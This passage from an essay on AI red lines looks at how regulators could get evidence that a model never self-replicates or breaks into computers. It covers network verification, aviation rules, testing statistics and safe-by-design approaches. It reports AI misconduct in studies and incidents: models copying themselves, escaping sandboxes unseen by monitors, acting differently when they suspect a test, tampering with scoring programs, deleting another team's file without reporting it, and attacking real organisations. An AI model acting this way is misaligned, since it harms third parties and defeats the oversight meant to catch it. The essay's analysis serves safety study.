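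Engineers faced this problem with ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its advice originally came from a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Developers trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. It takes five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn.

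Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the system had passed them all, the rule of three would put its failure rate below one in 500,000 for encounters of that kind, but it could still fail on an input between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to rule out such failures.

Each neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If engineers knew which neurons were passing on zero, the network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve quickly. But 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations, and Reluplex avoids trying them all. It searches for an input that would violate the property, and lets some neurons' values temporarily break this rule while it adjusts the numbers. It then repairs these neurons one by one, and examines a neuron's zero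 and positive cases separately only when repeated repairs fail. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input violates the property.

The main results were as follows.

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (lower is better) | Proof for 41 networks; no answer in time for 4 |
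| Similar | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proof for 1 network; violations in 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | The network never advises "clear of conflict" | Proof for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | The network advises a strong right turn | Proof for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation | The network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
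| Large vertical separation after a "weak left" | The network advises "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample in the 1 network tested |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. The engineers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification. A law that enforced the specification literally would have grounded all 35 networks.

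The proofs had other limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its answers. They proved statements about the advice but left for later whether a drone that follows it avoids a collision. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing. Katz and colleagues also showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

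### Larger networks, narrower claims

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then. At an annual contest in 2026, organizers gave tools less than two minutes for each ACAS Xu question, though some had originally taken days. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tool computes upper and lower limits on what each layer can output, and splits the problem into smaller cases where those limits are too loose.

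Parameter counts alone make verification look more advanced than it is. The largest network in the contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the questions about it are much narrower. A typical question about an image classifier is whether its label for one particular picture stays the same when the pixels change slightly, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover whole ranges of flight situations. The contest also includes control systems for which tools must prove a property over the entire range of operation, but those networks have at most a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

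Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. Two of the vision transformers in the contest have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and their designers cut the layers to two or three so that the tools might be able to verify them. Another benchmark includes transformers among image-generating networks of 500,000 to 68 million parameters, but those networks take only five numbers as input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, called neural network verification an open problem, and the 2026 report repeats this judgment.

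Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One classifier in the 2026 contest, trained this way on small color pictures, labels 84 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and a tool could certify 66 percent against very small changes. For a similar network that had to withstand changes four times as large, the figures are 57 and 35 percent. Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art for certified robustness.

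One benchmark in the contest tests something close to a behavioral red line. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human, so the benchmark includes a network that detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each question into 30 numbers, which a network of about 4,000 parameters then classifies. The designers reworded the sample questions in many ways and drew a box around the numbers for each group of variants. A tool then tries to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box as such a question. The proof does not cover the language model, which determines whether a new wording falls inside one of the boxes.

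Some researchers have tried to verify language models themselves. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computed guaranteed limits on the outputs of transformers with up to 265,000 parameters, taking about 54 seconds per input at the largest size. It also tested BERT-tiny, a very small pretrained language model, on judging whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Depending on the settings, the method certified the model's output for 27 to 29 of 30 samples under tiny variations of the input. These variations change the numbers that represent a text, and they may be too small to turn it into any other sentence that a user could type. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proved when a model the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, closes a quotation mark, but only for a declared set of prompts and after its researchers had built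 a special circuit for the task. A proof that a model never copies itself would have to cover every prompt and long sequences of actions, in a network thousands of times larger.

AI may speed this work up. The tool that came second in 2026 was written with Anthropic's Claude Code over two months, and it answered only 56 fewer questions than the winner. But verification programs also contain mistakes. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Their long-term goal is for tools to produce proofs of their positive results that a separate program could check. This would also answer an objection from the blogger who reprinted Russell's essay in *Red Lines*, that a regulator would be unable to follow a proof after a dozen pages. The regulator would need to understand the property and trust the checking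 program, but would not have to read the proof.

### What aviation regulators ask of neural networks

European regulators do not require formal proof for every neural network used in aviation. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely "within its declared operational domain," the conditions its maker intends it for. The applicant has to show where the training data came from and how well they represent those conditions, test the system on abnormal cases, and plan how to detect declining performance after release. The amount of evidence required depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully checks its results.

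This is closer to a safety case than to the proofs about ACAS Xu. EASA acknowledges that developers may struggle to describe a trained system's behavior fully through requirements, the way they would describe conventional software. It does not bar such systems for that reason, but it insists that AI must not lower the level of safety. The most permissive of its four categories covers systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

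The aviation rules for AI are unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to build this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA extended its draft guidance to systems that learn by trial and error and to those that follow explicit symbolic rules. An industry committee has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aircraft. In August 2025 SAE International (2025), one of the two bodies behind the standard, was aiming to publish it in June 2026, while a listing by the other, EUROCAE, gave the end of 2026.

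Aviation's experience with neural networks is easy to misapply to chatbots. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, complained on an engineers' mailing list that many colleagues could not tell aviation's networks from those behind chatbots. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety*, Ladkin (2024) wrote that NASA had spent some three decades demonstrating neural networks that help control damaged or unusual aircraft, but that these have little in common with the systems behind ChatGPT. A flight-control network has a fixed job and a limited set of sensor readings, so its maker can define the range of conditions it must handle and test it thoroughly within that range.

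### What carries over to language models

Drug trials show that step 2 is too strong as a general claim, because a regulator can accept good statistical evidence about a product that nobody fully understands. Whether a language model's developer can supply such evidence depends on who uses the model, what they can feed into it, how often it changes and whether it behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use.

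Hostile users make random sampling unreliable because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a trillion gets a model to cross a red line. Three billion random prompts would very probably produce no violation, and the resulting upper bound of one violation per billion prompts would be correct for random prompts. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can publish it, and thousands of people can use it the next day.

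Nuclear regulators deal with attackers separately from equipment failures. The NRC describes the kind of attacker a plant must be able to repel, rather than estimating how often saboteurs will strike. An AI regulator could do the same, for instance by specifying a skilled user with a month and a million attempts. The developer would then have a definite claim to support, although withstanding one team's attempts would not show that the model could withstand a cleverer team's.

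The range of inputs is harder to limit. The proofs about ACAS Xu were possible partly because every input to the network consists of five numbers within known limits. A general-purpose chatbot accepts any text, and an agent also reads whatever it finds online. A developer could follow aviation's example and declare a domain, such as answering questions about train times with no access to other tools. That would make the evidence much stronger, but the approval would cover only the timetable assistant, not the general model inside it.

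Fault trees offer another way to use an opaque part, since a company could measure how often a model fails and arrange other safeguards around it. The pump example shows why a second copy of the same model is a risky safeguard. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden act in one task out of 1,000, and a checker misses one such attempt in 100. If the errors are independent, one task in 100,000 ends in a violation. If half of the attempts come from flaws that the checker shares, and it misses those attempts, the figure is at least one in 2,000. Pump makers can estimate the fraction of shared failures from decades of records, but AI companies have nothing comparable for models that are a few months old.

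Updates make such records hard to build up. A drug's active molecule stays the same while it is on sale, so evidence about it accumulates. After a developer retrains a language model, the old test results describe a different system, and n in the rule of three returns to zero unless the developer can show that the relevant behavior has not changed. Updates are less of a problem for formal proof because a computer can repeat it. Under the contest's time limits, running all 186 ACAS Xu questions takes at most six hours, so engineers could check a retrained network overnight.

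An AI system that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem. Patients who know which treatment they are getting may report different symptoms, so researchers conceal who receives the drug and who receives a placebo. An AI tester would have to conceal the test itself, from a model that may have been trained on published descriptions of similar tests. An ACAS Xu network receives only five numbers about two aircraft, so it cannot tell a simulated encounter from a real one. Even if it could, a proof would still hold, because it covers every input in the stated range, whether in a test or in real use. Without such a proof, the developer of a language model has to make tests indistinguishable from real use, or find evidence inside the model that detecting a test does not change its behavior.

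## One red line worked through: no unauthorized self-replication

Russell names self-replication more often than any other red line, and he usually lists it with breaking into computer systems. The two are connected because a copy needs a computer to run on, and a model without permission to use one would have to get in by force or deceit. Today, a developer could try to show a regulator that a model complies with both lines by testing it on a very large number of cases, or by showing that it lacks the ability to cross them.

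### Three trillion clean tests

OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or roughly 0.9 trillion a year, so a trillion requests a year is a fair round figure for a large service. Suppose the law tolerates one unauthorized copy a year across the service. The permitted rate is then one in a trillion requests, and by the rule of three the developer needs about 3 trillion tests without a violation, all drawn from the conditions of real use.

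If a service handles N requests a year and the law tolerates k violations, the developer needs 3N/k clean tests, or 3/k years of traffic, whatever the size of the service. The figures below are for a trillion requests a year.

| Violations tolerated per year | Clean tests needed | Same number of requests in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 trillion | 3 years |
| 12 | 250 billion | 3 months |
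| 1,000 | 3 billion | 26 hours |
| 1 million | 3 million | 95 seconds |

Three years is longer than most models stay current. Anthropic was still testing Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026 and had moved on to Mythos 5.2 by November. Any large company could meet the standard in the last row, but a law that allows a million unauthorized copies a year hardly sets a red line.

Long agent tasks cost far more to test than single prompts. In the cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026, each run took between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Three million runs of ten hours would take about 3,400 years of machine time. A company could spread the runs over many machines but would still have to pay for that time. Outside testers are in a worse position. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some of them said they were getting far less time with new models before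 release.

Somebody also has to decide whether the model broke the rule in each test. A checking program that wrongly raises the alarm once in a million tests would produce 3 million false alarms in 3 trillion, which people would have to investigate. The model's own account can't replace this checking. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited during its tests, they did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Using a second model as judge introduces its own error. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how well models follow written rulebooks, including those their own makers publish, and then had two further models re-score the same stored answers. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, but one model's score moved by as much as 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error that large is tolerable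 when choosing between products, but it makes the method useless for confirming a rate of one in a trillion. Rhodes and Singer also left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for content that the providers prohibit, so an outside tester may be unable to test the worst acts without the developer's permission.

If the forbidden act can happen only in a rare kind of situation, say one request in a million, the developer can test that kind of situation alone. A failure rate of one in a million within it amounts to one in a trillion overall, and 3 million clean tests would support the claim. Excluding some situations is easy to justify, since a model that can only return text to a reader has no means of starting a copy. Excluding the others requires knowing that they are harmless, and for an agent with a command line that is a prediction about the model's behavior. Step 2 of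 Russell's argument seemed weak for statistical evidence in general, but it applies here because the developer would have to run too many tests without these exclusions.

### Showing that a model cannot do it

Until the end of 2024, a developer could easily argue that a model was unable to replicate itself, and so avoid having to understand the model. That December, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported on two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, each with about 70 billion parameters. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on the computer that held the model's files, and told it to replicate itself. Meta's model produced a running, separate copy in half of its trials, and Alibaba's did so in nine out of ten. In their 2025 follow-up, which supplied the definition of self-replication quoted earlier, 11 of 32 systems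 succeeded, including some small enough to run on a personal computer.

These conditions made the task easier. The models had access to their own files, and copying files and starting a program is routine system administration. To survive without permission, a copy would also need a computer that the model's owner did not control, a way to pay for it or take it, and protection against being switched off.

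RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, tested those further steps separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining money, computing power and the model's files, installing the files elsewhere and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 families. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating at that time.

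Replication fails if any step fails, so the steps act as an AND gate in a fault tree. But weakness at several steps gives less protection than it appears to. A model that completes each of four independent steps half the time will complete all four in one of 16 attempts on average, and has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 47 attempts. A sound argument from inability therefore needs at least one step that the model practically never completes, however often it tries.

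In 2026 models have been getting past more of these steps. During one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 had to open accounts with outside services. It failed to raise the money for one way of opening them, then found a free one. In a simulation by AISI, researchers told models to escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. According to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the institute's findings, 45 percent of the attempts that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The developer had switched off its safeguards for the test, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the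 most complicated actions.

None of this amounts to sustained self-replication in the wild, and Anthropic's October warning about consumer devices implied that small models were not yet capable of it. Researchers keep testing for it, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes escape scenarios that check whether models multiply their resources or act to survive. So the argument from inability can still be made for self-replication, but for a new model it may stop being true within a year.

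It also works differently for different kinds of model. The largest commercial models run on their developers' own servers, and their files are too big for an ordinary computer. Such a model may have every skill that replication requires but be unable to replicate because it cannot reach its own files. This barrier depends on the company's security, which a regulator can inspect, and a later version of the model does not automatically remove it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot rely on this barrier, because any user can give the model its own files, as Pan and colleagues did. The duty would then fall hardest on open models, including small ones that are otherwise much less capable.

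The argument that models are unable to break into computers no longer holds at the frontier. In August 2026, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that its coming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By September, it had placed GPT-6 Astra in the critical category. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that this was the first OpenAI model to be classified that way, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

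OpenAI released the model anyway, first to selected organizations and then more widely, with its strongest cyber abilities reserved for trusted testers. To justify the release, OpenAI cites stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does during internal use, and training that makes it harder to talk into misbehaving than its predecessor. These may be good reasons to think that the model will not break in, or that something will stop it. But OpenAI has given up the argument that the model is unable to break in, which was the only argument that didn't require understanding the model.

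### From test conditions to real use

Once a model is able to self-replicate, its developer has to argue from how it behaves in tests to how it will behave in use. According to ifeng, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96 percent of the runs in one test, a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on the idea. But suppose a regulator counted only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion. If 4 percent of runs qualified, the developer would need 75 trillion tests to obtain 3 trillion that counted. Even these might not be typical, because a model is most likely to overlook a test when the situation is dull, and dull situations offer few opportunities to break into other systems.

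Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. For its system card, the document in which a developer reports on a new model, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of automated behavior tests. A judge then scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. In 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the score was high enough to connect that awareness with a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed. The objection is serious for a duty of proof. If models behave a little better when they suspect a test, the developer can add a margin for it, but nobody can say what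 margin would be enough without knowing the size and direction of the effect.

Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, has found that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being evaluated. It warns that this could hide dangerous abilities as well as dangerous tendencies. This also weakens the argument that a model won't replicate itself because it can't, since a model that holds back in a test of its skills looks like one that lacks them.

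Tests can also mislead when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested and only the circumstances change. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company chat. An environmental regulation covered purchases over $1,000, and each model had to recommend one of five suppliers of toner cartridges. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The study ran every combination of conditions 25 times.

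When the instructions said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Using the statistics from the previous section, 25 trials without a violation put the failure rate below about 11 percent with 95 percent confidence. The researchers then described the regulation in softer terms, added that an audit was unlikely and the fine small, and had the employee mention an urgent deadline. Compliance dropped to 9 percent for one model, 8 percent for another and zero for the remaining ten. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked for, restored full compliance in only one model.

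The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The softer wording said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, which is hardly an instruction, and several things changed between the two conditions. Most of the twelve were also cheaper models that companies can adapt, rather than the strongest on the market. A developer would train a model not to copy itself instead of putting a note in its instructions, and such training might hold up better under a deadline. The experiment still undermines the inference from the first set of trials to the second. The 11 percent bound was correct for the conditions in which the researchers obtained it, but the later conditions differed only by a few ordinary sentences of the kind office workers type every day. Okamoto and colleagues also found that neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training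 predicted which models would keep complying.

Results for one model are weak evidence about the next. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them or by crossing a boundary they should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives cheating rates from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists two versions of Google's newer Gemini 4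 at 8.0 and 18.6 percent.

The range shows that developers can greatly reduce cheating without being able to explain the model. A regulator who only wanted the worst products off the market could enforce a limit of 5 percent. But cheating is a much milder and more common fault than self-replication, and 0.8 percent is still 8 billion times the rate of one in a trillion.

Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave, and it counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8 percent. In its November 2026 contest, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. The contestants were trying to cause other kinds of misconduct, but someone who wanted a model to copy itself could be just as persistent.

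### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026 several models crossed the second red line during their developers' tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization, with three organizations affected in all.

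In all these exercises, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the exercises. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Another, Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems installed it. The first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

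A safety case for these tests would have assumed that the model could not reach the outside world. Every later step could have been valid, and a formal proof built on the same assumption would have passed a proof checker, but the conclusion would still have been false because the assumption was false. A drug trial that leaves out pregnant women or a fault tree that leaves out tsunamis has the same weakness, except that here the developer was certain of the assumption and had written it into the instructions.

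In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the setup. It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and that one had stopped when it realized its target was real. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and took back part of this explanation because it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

The researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points, each time changing the evidence to make the outside world look more real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the history of the run, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.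 The model that had stopped on its own may have done so by luck, since it went on attacking in most reruns.

By September the company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources, and had found four incidents and seven runs in total. That rate, about one run in 69 million transcripts, would mean roughly 14,500 break-ins a year at a trillion requests a year. This is not a forecast, because most of the transcripts involved no internet access and the seven runs came from exercises in attacking computers, with the released product's safeguards switched off. Even the largest search of this kind is far too small to confirm the tolerances in the table. If all 481 million transcripts had been clean and had resembled real use, they would still have been consistent with about 6,000 violations a year.

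Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. According to the July account, none of the models in the first three incidents copied itself out of the company's systems or deliberately tried to escape.

A behavioral red line concerns the act rather than the blame for it, and the owners of the real systems had not agreed to the act. The models might be less to blame because they were following orders, like a person who is told to attack a practice target and hits the wrong building. But a mistaken belief doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in AISI's own tests of Mythos 5, where the institute had deliberately left the internet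 connection on, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

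Anthropic had audited these models before release and the audits gave no warning, which is the most important fact for a duty of proof. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. A developer who tests only the dangerous situations as a shortcut has to list them first, and this one was missing from the list. Anthropic has since added a test for it, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

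### Finding a fault and showing that there is none

The tests that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra worked as intended. But while testing can establish that a model deceives people from a single convincing example, it can't establish that the model never does, however many honest answers it gives.

If a model fails once in 100 runs, 300 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, so a company has little excuse for releasing a model with a fault that common. If the model fails once in a trillion runs, the tester needs 3 trillion runs for the same chance. Testing is therefore a good way to keep plainly bad models off the market, but it can't do much to certify the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, which makes it a better candidate for approval than its predecessor but doesn't show that it would never copy itself.

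AISI drew the same distinction after testing whether two Claude models would sabotage safety research. Neither did so spontaneously. AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that models would never do it, because the two models might have recognized the test and the researchers had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

At present, a developer can offer only an argument in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes one for Mythos 5 and another model. It claims that the models are "unlikely" to be hiding strong abilities and that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely." The evidence for the second claim comes from experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. The report also claims that other measures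 would probably limit the damage if something did go wrong. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks.

This is recognizably a safety case, and a regulator could question each claim in it. A law that accepted "very unlikely" might permit Mythos 5. A law that set a maximum probability would require Anthropic to say how unlikely a violation is. For the red line on break-ins, the company would also have to explain why its estimate is credible given the seven runs in which its models had already crossed that line.

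## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and AI built from understood parts

In step 5 of his argument, Russell predicts that companies barred from selling language models will build AI from parts they understand. They would need a design to switch to, and Russell and his colleagues have described several. Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, has paid for work on one of them. Some of these designs support strong proofs, but so far only for jobs much narrower than a chatbot's.

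### A program whose parts have meanings

A short probabilistic program in Russell's *Safe AI*, a set of lecture slides, can serve as an example of well-founded AI. Its purpose is to catch people who open many accounts on a website and use them to recommend one another. In words, its rules are roughly these:

1. The number of people is uncertain, with a middle estimate of 1,000.
2. Each person is honest or dishonest, and the expected share of honest people is 20 in 21.
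3. An honest person has exactly one login, while a dishonest person typically has about 100.
4. Logins with the same dishonest owner usually do business with each other much more often than other pairs do. When they do, one recommends the other 99 percent of the time.

Each rule is a claim about the website that a person can read and dispute. The computer uses the laws of probability to infer the likely owners from the site's records of who recommended whom.

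Rule 3 alone implies that anyone who owns two different logins is dishonest, because an honest owner has exactly one. This holds whatever the records show and whatever numbers the other rules contain.

A second property resembles a red line that allows a set rate of violations. Suppose the website suspends a login only when the program puts the chance that the login's owner is honest below 1 percent. Since every suspended login meets this condition, the expected share of honest owners among them is also below 1 percent. This bound follows from the rules if they describe the website correctly and the computer calculates the probabilities exactly, whereas a drug company would need a trial to support such a bound. For large programs, computers usually have to approximate the probabilities.

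A language model might catch more fake accounts, but its developer could not derive either property from its parameters. The probabilistic program, however, classifies anyone who keeps one login for work and another for home as dishonest, with certainty. The proof is valid, but rule 3 is wrong, and an engineer can at least find and change it, although the first property then no longer holds.

The example needs only a few rules because catching fake accounts is a narrow job. Nobody has written down comparable rules for drafting a letter or planning a holiday.

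### Assistance games and a Minecraft builder

According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell told an Oxford audience in February 2025 that the machine in an assistance game is unsure what people want, so it will ask permission and let them switch it off.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a pile of papers. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner wants this, which would make the result worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the owner would hate it, which would make the result worth −10. Throwing the papers out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the owner will stop the robot if it is wrong, so the robot asks.

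This result assumes that the owner answers reliably. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, which falls below 2 once e exceeds 0.4. A robot that believes its owner is wrong more often than that would expect to do better by acting without asking. Russell says only that "under certain assumptions" researchers can prove that people will be happy with the outcome.

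Most earlier work on assistance games allowed only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) allowed about 10^400 in the computer game Minecraft, where an assistant had to help a player build a structure but could not see the plan. The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated human player on structures that had not appeared in training. Together they completed 79.8 percent of the goal on average, and the assistant built 27.0 percent of it. The simulated player needed 158 actions.

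This greatly increases the number of goals, but the assistant is a neural network trained by trial and error. The theorem about deference applies to a machine that solves the game perfectly, and a regulator would have to examine another black box to learn how close this assistant comes to that. Assistance games may give a machine a better objective, but they do not by themselves make it easier to prove that the machine will never copy itself.

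### Oracles and code that carries a proof

A formal oracle has the narrower job of choosing the next step in an argument. People supply the assumptions and the rules of inference, and a checking program rejects any step that breaks the rules. Every accepted step is therefore true if the assumptions are, however the AI chooses it, so the part that chooses could be opaque. Russell told the FAR AI audience that such a system cannot lie to people or try to manipulate them.

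A formal oracle also supports a stronger argument from inability than those developers have made for language models. If it can output only the number of a valid step, it cannot start a copy of itself, however good it becomes at mathematics. The developer would still have to show that the computer has no other connection to the outside. An oracle's answers could also be true and still dangerous. Starting from the laws of chemistry and a list of ingredients, it could correctly derive a recipe for a nerve agent, so valid reasoning alone would not keep it from crossing a red line against weapons advice.

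Russell also wants computers to run only software that comes with a proof of safety. In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, a supplier attaches a proof to each program that it obeys a published safety policy, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Suppose the policy forbids writing outside a program's own memory. A program that fills 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99, needs a proof that its counter stays in that range. It does, because the counter starts at 0 and goes up by one each time, and the program stops after slot 99. Finding such a proof may take skill, but checking it is mechanical, and the receiver does not have to trust the supplier.

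Russell would build the checker into hardware, which would also stop developers who have no interest in obeying the law. To speed up the switch to such hardware, he suggested that software might be designed not to run on hardware without a checker.

Verifying only the program that runs a language model would do little to control the model's behavior. The program mostly multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and an engineer could prove that it never writes outside its memory. But the model's parameters are data that the program reads, so the same program, with the same proof, could run a harmless model or a dangerous one. A proof that the model won't copy itself would have to cover the parameters as well.

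### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Russell and other researchers proposed a family of designs they called guaranteed safe AI. Each has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

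Take a refrigerator for vaccines that spoil above 8°C. The thermostat is set to 5°C, and g is the number of degrees by which the temperature exceeds that setting. According to the world model, the controller removes a tenth of g each minute while the warm room adds at most 0.3 degrees. The specification is that g never exceeds 3. The verifier has to show that if g is at most 3 now, it will be at most 3 a minute later:

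next g ≤ 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 = 3

If the refrigerator starts at 8°C or below, the same reasoning applies to the next minute and every minute after it. The proof requires no testing, and it covers all future time, which no number of successful tests could do.

The world model sets only an upper limit on how much heat will enter, 0.3 degrees a minute, and the proof covers that worst case. Designers can handle other kinds of ignorance in the same way, by using a range of possible worlds instead of a single prediction. They can also state the guarantee as a probability. If the chance that too much heat will enter at some point during the year is at most one in 1,000, and the rest of the world model is correct, the chance of spoiled vaccines is also at most one in 1,000. If somebody leaves the door open, the world model is false and the guarantee no longer applies.

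The controller could be a neural network. The verifier would then have to prove that the network reduces g by at least a tenth in every state it might encounter. Existing tools can check properties of this kind for small networks. A language model with internet access would need a world model that included its users and the computers it can reach.

### What ARIA set out to build

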